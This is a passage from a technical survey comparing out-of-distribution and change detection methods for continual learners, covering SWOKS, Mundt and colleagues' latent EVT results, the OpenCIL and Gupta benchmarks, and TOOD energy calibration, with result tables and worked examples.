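Here $\tilde\mu_t$ is the median of recent similarities, $\tilde\sigma_t$ is their median absolute deviation and $\kappa_d$ sets how much ordinary variation to ignore. The alarm triggers when $S_t$ exceeds $\kappa_h \tilde\sigma_t$. With a median of 0.90, a deviation of 0.02, $\kappa_d = 0.5$ and $\kappa_h = 5$, the alarm threshold is 0.10. A single batch with a similarity of 0.84 raises $S_t$ from zero to 0.05, and normal batches then bring it back down. Three consecutive batches at 0.85 raise $S_t$ from zero to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, so the third triggers the alarm.

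Yuan and colleagues say this needs no threshold tuning for each dataset, which is fair insofar as the alarm level adapts to the stream. But the buffer size still affects detection, which was generally best at 512 and considerably worse with smaller buffers. The divergence can't identify what changed, so after an alarm, a model that handles both images and text inspects the images farthest from the buffer and classifies the change as new classes, a new domain, corruption or a false alarm.

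A change in distribution also need not match a boundary that people would draw. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses the parameter directions that matter to each batch instead of a divergence between features. In a stream of text datasets, its method extended the existing component when the data moved from MNLI to CB, but started a new one when the data moved from CB to WiC. MNLI and CB both test whether one statement follows from another, so reusing what the learner knew seems sensible, even though a benchmark would count it as a missed boundary.

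### When the agent changes its own data

In lifelong reinforcement learning, an agent learns a series of tasks by acting and receiving rewards. A new task may differ from the old one only in what earns a reward, so observations alone may not reveal the change. In *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dick, Nath and colleagues therefore join the network's features to the action and the reward. They multiply the reward by the square root of the number of features to give it more weight relative to the many feature values.

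SWOKS, a method from Dick and colleagues, repeatedly measures the sliced Wasserstein distance between the newest data and an older block as data arrive. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether recent distances are larger than earlier ones. Because the test is repeated indefinitely, false alarms accumulate. At a significance level of 0.001, a thousand independent tests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. The usual correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, but here that number has no limit. Dick and colleagues instead multiply the earlier distances by 1.1, so that small increases no longer count. They chose this factor by experiment and did not determine its exact effect on the error rates.

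The agent's own learning also shifts the data, even when the task stays the same, because the agent reaches different places and earns different rewards as its behaviour improves. SWOKS therefore switches detection off for the first 50,000 steps of a new task and uses learning algorithms that change behaviour gradually. To check whether an old task has returned, it has to let the agent act with its old policy again, because the stored data reflect how the agent behaved then.

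*A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2024) applies the Wasserstein distance to embeddings of the agent's behaviour and uses a permutation test instead of a manual threshold. However, the test could still flag a behavioural shift caused by ordinary learning as a change in the environment.

### Stored features and a changing encoder

All these comparisons assume that the same encoder produced the reference and new features, but a continual learner's encoder changes whenever it trains. Suppose an update shifts the mean of a standard normal feature from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance unchanged. Familiar data would then have a squared Fréchet distance of 1 from the stored reference, almost seven times the distance produced by 5% outliers in the earlier example, and would raise an alarm even though only the encoder had changed.

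A frozen encoder, as in LargeMonitor, keeps old and new features comparable but limits the detector to differences that the pretrained model already represents. That may be enough for photographs of objects but not for, say, an unusual kind of medical scan.

H2ST avoids stale features by storing images and re-encoding them with the current network at every test. Gupta and colleagues describe the same remedy for methods that store class averages and recompute them from saved examples after each stage. A mean and covariance stored without the images can't be updated this way, and they save little space. For 512 features they take about 530 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, compared with about 610 kilobytes for 200 uncompressed CIFAR images.

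Encoding the stored images again also has weaknesses. A learner that uses replay has trained on these images, so its encoder may place them slightly differently from new images of the same classes, and a sensitive test could detect the difference. Encoding them again cannot restore distinctions that the network has forgotten. If the encoder now maps 3s and 8s to the same region, a batch of 8s will match the stored 3s.

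## Which criterion does best when all are applied to the same model?

Published detection results mostly come from different networks, so a better result may reflect a better network rather than a better criterion. Mundt and colleagues largely avoid this problem with their joint VAE, whose shared encoder let them compute three criteria for every test image. These were the classifier's entropy, the reconstruction loss and the latent EVT score, which is high when the image's code lies abnormally far from every known class. Only the latent EVT score worked on every dataset they tried, although reconstruction loss sometimes beat it.

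### Three criteria on one encoder

The experiment used three models, trained separately on FashionMNIST (clothing), MNIST and AudioMNIST (spectrograms of spoken digits). Each threshold accepts 95% of the validation images from the known dataset. The test used new images from the known dataset and images from six others, including KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The joint model is named OCDVAE in the 2019 preprint and OpenVAE in the 2022 journal version, but both report the same figures.

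The table shows the percentage of each test set that the joint models flagged. A model should flag about 5% of its own dataset (in brackets) and 100% of the others.

| Trained on | Criterion | MNIST | Fashion | Audio | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Entropy | 66.9 | (5.1) | 61.9 | 56.1 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Fashion | Reconstruction | 0.6 | (5.5) | 63.0 | 28.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
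| Fashion | Latent EVT | 96.2 | (5.2) | 94.8 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | Entropy | (3.9) | 95.2 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.0 |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | (5.1) | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Latent EVT | (4.4) | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Audio | Entropy | 99.2 | 89.3 | (5.7) | 99.2 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 85.8 |
| Audio | Reconstruction | 0.6 | 38.5 | (4.0) | 36.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
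| Audio | Latent EVT | 99.9 | 99.5 | (5.1) | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The clothing model's reconstruction loss flags only 0.6% of handwritten digits as unfamiliar, compared with about 5% of known clothes, so it detects digits less often than random flagging at that 5% rate would. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for patterned shirts and other clothes that are hard to reconstruct. A digit is mostly black, so even a poor copy of its few strokes adds little to the total loss.

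Colour photographs have detail almost everywhere, and a decoder trained on clothing gets much of it wrong, so their reconstruction losses exceed the threshold nearly every time. Reconstruction also does so well for the MNIST model because almost anything is harder to rebuild than a digit on a black background. A threshold set on digits is therefore low enough to detect the other datasets.

Entropy has no such clear pattern. It works well for the digit model but catches only 38% to 67% of the unfamiliar images for the clothing model, so this classifier is often as confident about a house number as about a shoe. Latent EVT never falls below 94.8% in the table. For the clothing model, it trails reconstruction by two to four points on colour photographs, a small loss given that it also catches the digits.

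Mundt and colleagues also found latent EVT less sensitive to the exact threshold. It accepted most known clothes and rejected most unfamiliar images across a wide range of rejection levels, whereas small changes to the entropy or reconstruction threshold changed the results a lot. Some of this difference comes from scale, because the Weibull step can stretch a narrow gap between known and unknown images over much of the range from 0 to 1. The detection rates at 95% acceptance don't depend on the scale, so they are better evidence for comparing the criteria.

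### When the classifier and the autoencoder are separate

The same experiment also used a separate classifier and VAE for each dataset. Entropy and EVT come from the classifier, and reconstruction error comes from the VAE, which was trained without labels. This compares supervised and unsupervised criteria more cleanly than the joint model does, although the criteria no longer share a network.

| Trained on | Criterion | MNIST | Fashion | Audio | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
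|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Entropy | 74.7 | (5.5) | 69.7 | 77.9 | 24.9 | 28.8 | 36.6 |
| Fashion | Reconstruction | 5.5 | (5.3) | 64.1 | 31.3 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 97.2 |
| Fashion | EVT | 96.2 | (5.1) | 93.0 | 91.5 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| Audio | Entropy | 97.6 | 57.6 | (5.1) | 95.5 | 66.5 | 65.3 | 54.9 |
| Audio | Reconstruction | 6.2 | 46.3 | (4.4) | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 97.5 |
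| Audio | EVT | 99.8 | 78.7 | (5.0) | 99.5 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 88.7 |

For the clothing models, EVT does best on three unfamiliar datasets and reconstruction error does best on the other three, with a lead of about 28 points on CIFAR-10. Every criterion again works well for the separate MNIST models, flagging at least 90% of each unfamiliar dataset.

Joint training seems to help EVT considerably. Averaged over the six unfamiliar datasets, EVT's detection rate for clothing models rises from 83% with a separate classifier to 96% with the joint model, while the rates for entropy and reconstruction stay at 52% and about 65%. For the audio models, joint training also raises entropy's detection rate from 73% to 93%, but reconstruction's drops from 74% to 62%, mostly because the joint model misses Japanese characters that the separate VAE detects.

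The ranking of the separate models is also fragile. When Mundt and colleagues retrained them with dropout and averaged 50 runs per image, EVT on the clothing classifier fell to 61% on average. Reconstruction, the unsupervised criterion, rose to 86% and was then clearly ahead, largely because the retrained VAE now flagged 55% of MNIST and nearly all of KMNIST. Latent EVT stayed at 96% with the joint model, so the case for it depends on using it with joint training.

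### Does the classifier need a decoder?

A companion study, by Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, looked more closely at what joint training adds. It compared three models with similar encoders:

- a standard classifier;
- a variational classifier, which encodes each image as a cloud of codes but has no decoder;
- a generative model, which adds a decoder to the variational classifier.

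The third model differs from the second only in adding the decoder and its reconstruction loss, so comparing these two isolates the effect of those additions much better than comparing a standard classifier with a full joint VAE. The models were trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST or SVHN, and thresholds were again set to accept 95% of known validation data. The table gives the average percentage of inputs flagged over six unfamiliar datasets, calculated from the paper's results.

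| Model | Fashion, entropy | Fashion, EVT | MNIST, entropy | MNIST, EVT | SVHN, entropy | SVHN, EVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 34.3 | 54.6 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 60.4 | 67.0 |
| Variational classifier | 52.4 | 61.0 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 68.3 | 77.4 |
| Generative model | 51.2 | 91.1 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 92.0 |

For the models trained on clothing, adding a decoder raises the EVT figure by 30 points and leaves the entropy figure about the same. This fits the paper's suggestion that a decoder keeps more information about the image in the codes. All three models classify clothes about equally well (93.4% to 93.7% accuracy), so ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the difference.

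The decoder isn't always necessary. On MNIST, the variational classifier is slightly better at detection than the generative model. With dropout and 50 runs per image, the variational classifier trained on house numbers reaches an EVT average of 92.0%, the same as the generative model without dropout. Adding dropout to the generative model raises its average to 95.2%. For models trained on clothing images, dropout narrows the decoder's advantage from 30 points to 11.

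Mundt and colleagues conclude that open set detection "might require" generative models and call for larger experiments. Their results support a weaker claim, that a decoder often helps when EVT is applied to the codes. They also write that EVT beat entropy in all cases, but for the standard MNIST classifier entropy did better on four of the six datasets, including CIFAR-10, where it scored 91.1% against EVT's 87.6%.

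The companion study leaves out VAEs trained without a classifier, on the grounds that earlier work had shown their likelihoods to be unreliable. Its results therefore don't show whether an unsupervised criterion would have done better on any of these datasets.

### Labels, features and the choice of test data

Whether a criterion uses labels is a poor guide to how well it will do. Latent EVT did well and needs labels, but in the joint model it uses codes that reconstruction has also shaped, and without that influence it recognised far fewer photographs as unfamiliar. Entropy also uses labels, but it did worse than reconstruction on every set of colour images for the joint clothing and audio models.

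Comparing criteria on the features of one ordinary classifier gives a similar answer. *Beyond the Class Subspace* looks at classifiers whose training images all come from a single domain. In one set of its results, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports these AUROC values:

| Known images | Highest probability | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 98.4% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
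| Satellite (EuroSAT) | 94.8% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Fashion | 92.4% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Food | 79.4% | 87.4% | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| Garbage | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 92.7% |

The nearest-neighbour distance beats the highest probability on all five datasets, even though it ignores class labels. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses class averages, beats the nearest-neighbour distance. Some of this second gain may come from rescaling features by their spread, which doesn't need labels.

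*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a more controlled comparison. It summarises each image as a short vector of energies from a classifier's layers, then applies the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour distance or a small VAE's reconstruction error to that same vector. Because the VAE reconstructs energies instead of pixels, a black background no longer automatically makes an image easy to reconstruct. In both comparisons, though, the features were learned using labels.

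The choice of test data limits the comparison by Mundt and colleagues at least as much. Their datasets consist of small images, and most of the datasets look very different from one another. Telling a shirt from a colour photograph is much easier than noticing a new kind of shirt. A more relevant test for a continual learner would be to train the model on eight of the ten clothing classes and check whether the detector flags the other two. The closest result in their tables is the digit model's performance on KMNIST, whose images are also handwritten characters but come from a different collection and script.

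Some of the "unfamiliar" datasets contain familiar classes. SVHN shows the digits 0 to 9, so when an MNIST model rejects 99.7% of SVHN images, those rejections count as correct even though the images show digits. Rejecting them may be sensible if the model would misread them, but it isn't evidence that the model recognises new classes. In the companion study, the generative model trained on SVHN flagged 70.7% of MNIST digits with EVT, its lowest EVT figure for any unfamiliar dataset, but a user might reasonably want it to read those digits instead.

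The comparison also contains no divergence criterion. Mundt and colleagues could have included the joint VAE's divergence from the prior with almost no extra work. Batch tests are harder to include fairly because they don't give a result for each image. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies a model for tabular data, solves this by applying every criterion to whole batches. Softmax confidence, entropy, energy, Mahalanobis distance and tests on the model's internal features each have a threshold that allows false alarms on 5% of known batches. A similar set-up would show whether a divergence adds any information beyond a batch's average entropy or EVT score.

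### The contest on a sequence of tasks

Mundt and colleagues tested detection after a model had learned one dataset. In their experiments with sequential tasks, they measured classification and reconstruction, and they note in the journal version that these experiments leave out the problem of unknown data. We therefore can't infer from the high detection rates how latent EVT would perform after the fifth task, when the encoder has changed and replayed images have replaced much of the original data.

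*Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) compared supervised and unsupervised criteria throughout two learning sequences, using the highest softmax probability, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a VAE. One sequence divided the 200 classes of TinyImageNet into ten groups and used later groups as unknown data. The other contained eight datasets, starting with flowers and indoor scenes and ending with letters and house numbers.

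On TinyImageNet, the highest softmax probability did best overall, while the Mahalanobis distance and the VAE did considerably worse. On the eight datasets, softmax and ODIN were again strong. The VAE did reasonably well after the first task but soon got worse because it forgot earlier tasks.

This seems to reverse the result from Mundt and colleagues, where classifier confidence was often the weak criterion, probably because each learner's protection against forgetting also protected the softmax output. The Mahalanobis distance used averages from earlier versions of the network, and the VAE lacked effective protection of its own. Latent EVT may not have the same problem, because Mundt and colleagues refit it after each task. However, no study seems to have compared it with entropy and reconstruction on one model after every task, so this possible advantage remains unconfirmed.

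In *incDFM*, Rios, Ahuja and colleagues object that the best figures in the study behind the softmax result depend on being told which task each image belongs to, which a deployed learner would rarely know. The objection is fair, but the drop without task labels is modest. In a later round of TinyImageNet runs by Aljundi and colleagues, the softmax criterion averaged an AUROC of 78.2% or 80.3% with task labels, depending on the learner, and 76.6% to 78.0% without them, for learners that replayed stored images and had one shared output layer.

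A bigger concern is that the known test set contained only images that the learner classified correctly. At the end of the sequence, the learners with a shared output layer classified 26% to 33% of images correctly, so the test left out most familiar images in the later stages. The omitted images were probably the ones with the lowest softmax confidence, and a detector in use would have to handle them too.

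A frozen encoder avoids some of these problems. *CONCLAD* (Rios, Ndiour and colleagues, 2024) uses a network pretrained without labels and reconstructs its features instead of pixels. For each known class, principal component analysis finds the main directions in which the features vary. The detector projects a new feature vector $u$ onto those directions and back, and the difference between $u$ and the result is the feature reconstruction error, $\mathrm{FRE}$. Unlike ordinary reconstruction error, $\mathrm{FRE}$ needs class labels, because a separate projection is fitted for each class.

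CONCLAD also learns about new classes from the unlabelled images it is sorting. A person labels a small sample, and the system fits rough projections for the new classes they contain. It then scores each image by

$$S(u) = \frac{\min_{j \in \text{old}} \mathrm{FRE}_j(u)}{\mathrm{FRE}_m(u)}$$

where $m$ is the new class that best seems to fit the image. An error of 4 for the nearest old class and 2 for the new one gives a score of 2, while errors of 2 and 4 give 0.5. The system labels the highest-scoring images itself, asks a person about ambiguous ones, refits the projections and repeats.

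Rios and colleagues compared this with a learner that used entropy for both detection and automatic labelling. Both learners used the same frozen features and had human labels for at most about 1% of the images. The values are AUROC averaged over the tasks.

| Method | ImageNet-21K | Plants | Satellite images | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCLAD | 96.0% | 73.6% | 99.3% | 80.6% |
| CONCLAD without automatic labels | 77.2% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 64.1% |
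| Entropy with automatic labels | 69.9% | 60.6% | 66.8% | 59.5% |

Entropy did better without automatic labels, because too many of the ones it chose were wrong, but it still trailed full CONCLAD. Without its own automatic labels, CONCLAD lost most of its lead over the entropy learner in the table. CONCLAD's advantage therefore comes largely from using the incoming images to learn what the new classes look like, which a detector that must judge each image on arrival can't do.

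## Does detection survive a long sequence of tasks?

Detection usually gets worse as a learner adds tasks, sometimes even while it still classifies its old classes well. Two large benchmarks measured the decline, one using images from other datasets and the other using classes the learner had not yet learned. Later work attributes the decline partly to the scale of the logits and partly to degraded features. A simple correction can often fix the scale, but it can't restore the features.

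### Sixty combinations on foreign images

*OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) combined four class-incremental learners with 15 detectors. One learner, iCaRL, assigns each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. BiC and WA correct the final layer's bias towards new classes, and FOSTER adds capacity to the network as it learns. All four learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes, and ImageNet in ten steps of a hundred. After every step, the detectors had to separate the classes learned so far from six foreign datasets, at a constant ratio of OOD to known images. Each detector either used the trained network unchanged or fine-tuned an extra final layer on frozen features, so none affected classification accuracy.

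AUROC dropped quickly over the early steps and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling to the end. Miao and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to two biases. The learner becomes less confident about images from old classes than about many OOD images, so the detector rejects the old classes. It also assigns OOD images to the newest classes with high confidence, because those classes dominate its recent training data. A digit classifier that has just learned 8 and 9 might flag a clean 0 as OOD and classify a letter B as an 8. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept the 0 also accepts the B.

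Their remedy, bi-directional energy regularisation (BER), fine-tunes the extra final layer for ten epochs with two energy penalties added to the usual classification loss. For the new classes, it blends pairs of images from different classes,

$$\bar x = \beta x_i + (1-\beta)\,x_j$$

and uses the blends as stand-ins for OOD images. The aim is low energy for real images of new classes and high energy for the blends. (The printed penalty has its signs reversed. With energy defined in the usual way, it would do the opposite.) For the old classes, BER blends stored images with new ones and lowers the energy of the result, so that the learner treats the area around the old classes as known.

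Miao and colleagues don't make OOD stand-ins from the old classes. Stored examples tend to lie near the centre of their class, so raising the energy of blends between them would shrink the region the learner accepts. They do blend old images with new ones to add variety, but the paper sets the weight of the new image to 0.002. If that is the literal mixing weight, each blend is 99.8% old image, and any benefit comes from the energy penalty rather than from added variety.

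The table shows AUROC averaged over the six foreign datasets and all steps.

| Learner | CIFAR-100, highest probability | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, BER | ImageNet, energy | ImageNet, BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 67.8% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| BiC | 66.7% | 69.8% | 71.8% | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| WA | 70.5% | 73.0% | 76.8% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| FOSTER | 71.7% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 69.4% | 70.5% |

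BER had the highest AUROC with every learner on both datasets, but its lead over the next best detector was always less than one point. Its false positive rate at 95% recall was still 75% to 79% on CIFAR-100 and about 87% on ImageNet. With iCaRL, it raised AUROC from 56.2% to 62.6% on textures and from 86.6% to 91.6% on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much like those of a future CIFAR-100 task, it gained only 0.9 points.

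More accurate learners tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-100, but not on ImageNet. On ImageNet, WA was more accurate than BiC (52.2% against 49.6%) but had a lower AUROC averaged over all the detectors (67.0% against 69.4%).

### Twenty tasks and classes still to come

The benchmark by Gupta and colleagues treats future classes as OOD. It combines 15 learners with 14 detectors on CIFAR-100, split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. Adding three training methods meant to improve detection brings the total to 462 combinations.

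The most reliable detectors were among the simplest: the highest softmax probability, entropy, the maximum logit and energy. OpenMax and the Mahalanobis distance scored much lower with almost every learner. Aljundi and colleagues also found that softmax confidence remained more reliable over a sequence of tasks than distances to stored class averages.

Gupta and colleagues report how much each training method changed the AUROC of the highest softmax probability, from which one can calculate the values for the ordinary learners. The table lists these values beside classification accuracy averaged over all stages.

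| Learner | Accuracy, 5 tasks | Accuracy, 20 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data kept | 74.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Plain replay | 55.9% | 53.8% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| ER-ACE | 59.0% | 55.5% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| BiC | 64.0% | 59.4% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| iCaRL | 62.9% | 49.7% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
| LwF | 53.7% | 35.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
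| DynamicER | 61.7% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |

The future-class test changes as the model learns, so the learner that keeps all its data is a useful control. It is tested on the same splits as the others and stays at about 74% regardless of the number of tasks. The decline in the other rows therefore comes mostly from learning in sequence with little old data.

With 20 tasks, DynamicER, which adds a new part to its network for every task, is more accurate than plain replay, but its AUROC is ten points lower and close to chance. Even LwF, which stores no images and classifies far fewer correctly, detects new classes slightly better than DynamicER. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong learner is necessary for good detection but not sufficient. DynamicER's results are clear evidence that a strong learner is not sufficient, but LwF's better detection is hard to reconcile with the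 claim that one is necessary.

The training methods helped some learners and badly damaged others. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outside images, here 300,000 of them. With plain replay over 20 tasks, it raised AUROC from 63.9% to 70.6% and lowered accuracy by about one point. With iCaRL, it cut accuracy from 49.7% to 21.5% and also lowered AUROC. LogitNorm, which constrains the size of the logits during training, raised BiC's AUROC by 3.2 points but lowered its accuracy by 22 points. PixMix, which mixes fractal patterns into the training images, was much safer, and over 20 tasks it improved detection for every learner in the table except ER-ACE.

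### When a distance beats the joint model

The Mahalanobis distance did best with iCaRL, where its result was 12% better than with the learner that kept all data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that learners built around class averages suit detectors that measure distance to those averages.

Another possible explanation is how the benchmark calibrates the detector. It computes each class's statistics when the class arrives and doesn't recompute them when it updates the detector for later tasks. Keeping all the data protects a learner's accuracy, but its features can still shift during training, which leaves the old averages out of date. iCaRL uses distillation to stay close to its earlier outputs, and it forgot the least of the 15 learners, so its old averages may have stayed more accurate. If so, the learner that keeps all the data doesn't set an upper limit for the Mahalanobis distance, because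 the benchmark doesn't use that data to refresh the averages. Gupta and colleagues also point to work in which task-specific masks kept old features fixed and the Mahalanobis distance did well.

The benchmark includes no detector based on reconstruction error, so its ranking compares only criteria that use a classifier's outputs or features. The ranking can't show whether an autoencoder would have performed better or worse over 20 tasks.

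### Why latent EVT looked so much better

OpenMax's poor results seem to conflict with the earlier success of latent EVT, which also judges extreme distances. In the joint model of Mundt and colleagues, latent EVT flagged at least 94.8% of every unfamiliar dataset at a false alarm rate of about 5%. The difference in measures can't explain the gap, because a detector that catches 95% of OOD images at 5% false alarms has an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.95$, or about 90%, however it ranks the remaining images.

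The choice of test images explains part of the difference in results. Mundt and colleagues tested on datasets that mostly looked very different from the training data, while Gupta and colleagues tested on new classes from the same collection of photographs. But even images that look very different can be hard to detect. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, the energy score with iCaRL reached only 56% on textures.

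The features probably matter a lot too. EVT did far worse on Mundt and colleagues' standard clothing classifier than on their model with a decoder, and the learners in the later benchmark have no decoder. The benchmark learners' classes also overlap much more. The clothing models classified about 93% of images correctly, whereas no sequential learner in the benchmark finished above 52% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

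Finally, Mundt and colleagues measured detection on an encoder that no later task had changed, whereas OpenMax in the benchmark used old class statistics that were never refreshed. The two results are therefore compatible, but the existing experiments don't show how much of the gap each difference explains.

### Forgetting how to reject

The benchmarks mostly report averages, which can hide what happens to one particular task. ElAraby and colleagues follow each task separately and define its OOD forgetting as

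$$D_i = A_i(i) - A_i(N)$$

where $A_i(t)$ is the AUROC for telling images of task $i$ from a fixed set of foreign images once the learner has finished task $t$, and $N$ is the last task. If the digit reader separates 0s and 1s from letters with an AUROC of 95% at first and 70% after learning all ten digits, its OOD forgetting for that task is 25 points.

ElAraby and colleagues measured feature drift as one minus the centred kernel alignment between old and new features, the similarity measure that LargeMonitor applies to batches. Across continual-learning methods on CIFAR-10, drift correlated strongly with the loss of accuracy ($r = 0.880$) but only weakly with OOD forgetting ($r = 0.365$, $p = 0.270$). They take this as evidence that ordinary forgetting and OOD forgetting have different causes.

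That may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, and the scores themselves are more convincing. Each data point is one method, and the reported $p$-value implies only about eleven of them, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.365 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, which includes a strong relationship.

### The confidence gap

ElAraby and colleagues measured energy scores for iCaRL as it learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each. They reverse the sign of the energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input. Images from the first task scored about 18 on average just after the model learned that task. After the last task they scored about 6, while OOD images scored between 6 and 8. The AUROC for the first task fell by 35 points, although its classification accuracy stayed high.

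As training raises the logits of new classes, those of old classes become smaller by comparison, which is called the confidence gap. Replay requires only that the correct class have the highest logit, and doesn't constrain the overall size of the logits.

Suppose an image from the first task once had logits of 18 and 10 for that task's two classes. After more training, its logits for four classes are (6, −2, −3, −3). The correct class still leads by 8, and its softmax probability is above 99.9%. But the log-sum-exp has dropped from 18 to 6. A detector with a threshold of 12, chosen after the first task, would now reject the image even though the learner still classifies it correctly.

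This suggests using softmax confidence, which doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. It does help with DER, a replay method that also stores the network's earlier outputs. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 69.0% with DER, against 61.2% for energy. With iCaRL, however, energy did better, at 65.9% against 63.0%. The logits evidently don't all shift equally, and their absolute size still carries some useful information.

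ElAraby and colleagues also produced the gap in a synthetic experiment with 16 well-separated classes and OOD points at the centre between them. A small network learned two classes at a time. By the end, the newest task's energy was about 18 units higher than the first task's, although the data were no more crowded than at the start. The gap can therefore arise without any overlap in the data, but it may not come from the final layer alone, because the hidden layers presumably changed during training.

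### Manifold crowding

Distance-based detectors have a different problem, which ElAraby and colleagues call manifold crowding. Suppose the known images lie near 0 on a line and the detector rejects anything more than 3 units from the nearest known image. It rejects an OOD image at 5. Then the learner adds a class near 7. The same image is now about 2 units from known data, so the detector accepts it, although neither the image nor the old class has moved.

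In the five-task iCaRL run, the median distance from OOD images of house numbers to the nearest known image fell by about 28%, from 2.20 to 1.59. The old tasks' features had drifted little, so ElAraby and colleagues conclude that new classes had filled the space around the OOD images.

Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable, because adding points to a set can never increase the distance to its nearest member. If the features had not changed, the median could only have fallen or stayed level. Detection depends on whether OOD images get closer to the known data relative to how close known test images are, which the median doesn't measure. A network trained on all ten classes at once would also have to fit them into the same space, so a comparison with one would separate the effect of having more classes from the effect of learning them in sequence.

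### Correcting the scores task by task

Raising the scores to their old level would close the confidence gap, but it would not change the AUROC if the scores kept their order. A letter that scores 7 would still rank above a familiar digit 0 that scores 6. To improve the ranking, a correction has to raise the digit's score by more than the letter's, without labels showing which input is familiar.

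The method TOOD (Task-Aware OOD Score Calibration) does this by computing a separate energy for the classes of each task $t$:

$$E_t(x) = \log \sum_{c \in C_t} e^{h_c(x)}$$

Here $C_t$ contains the classes that arrived in task $t$, and $h_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. After each round of training, the learner passes stored images of every task through the network and records the average energy $\mu_t$ of each task's images for their own classes. It then lines up the averages and takes the highest corrected energy:

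$$S(x) = \max_t \big[\, E_t(x) + \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_t \,\big]$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the average for the newest task. The learner needs to know which classes arrived together, but nobody has to tell it which task a test image belongs to.

Suppose the average energy is 6 for the old task and 15 for the new one. The correction adds 9 to every energy for the old task.

| Image | Old-task energy | New-task energy | Ordinary energy | Corrected score |
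|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known image from the old task | 6 | 2 | 6.02 | 15 |
| OOD image that resembles a new class | 3 | 7 | 7.02 | 12 |
| OOD image that resembles an old class | 7 | 3 | 7.02 | 16 |

Ordinary energy ranks both OOD images above the known one. The correction moves the known image above the OOD image that resembles a new class, but not above the one that resembles an old class, because the known image and the old-class lookalike get the same 9 points. ElAraby and colleagues argue that the method works because OOD images don't activate any task strongly. The example suggests a narrower condition, that the correction helps when the learner mistakes OOD images for members of its newest classes, which is one of the biases that Miao and colleagues found. If the energies of known and OOD images overlap within one task, shifting that task's energies can't separate them.

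This basic version is called mean shift. Another version, robust anchor, uses medians and also equalises the spread of each task's scores. In the main experiments, both versions add a bonus equal to half the gap between the two highest corrected energies. The bonus helps iCaRL and DER but slightly hurts BiC, which already corrects its outputs.

Lining up the centres seems to be the essential step. When ElAraby and colleagues divided each task's energies by their spread without aligning the centres, AUROC fell 3.6 points below ordinary energy on average, while TOOD raised it by 3.1. The grouping of classes matters less, since splitting each task's classes into smaller groups lowered AUROC by only half a point. The correction also needs few images. On CIFAR-10, performance stabilised with 50 to 100 stored images in total. But if a learner keeps no replay store, someone still has to set aside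 known images from every task.

### Gains and failures of the correction

The next table compares mean shift with two uncorrected criteria. The values are AUROC, averaged at every stage over all tasks learned so far, and the ImageNet results come from single runs.

| Data | Learner | Highest probability | Energy | Energy with mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | iCaRL | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
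| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | BiC | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | DER | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | WA | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | LwF | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | iCaRL | 61.5% | 58.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | BiC | 64.8% | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | BiC | 57.7% | 59.2% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | DER | 62.4% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
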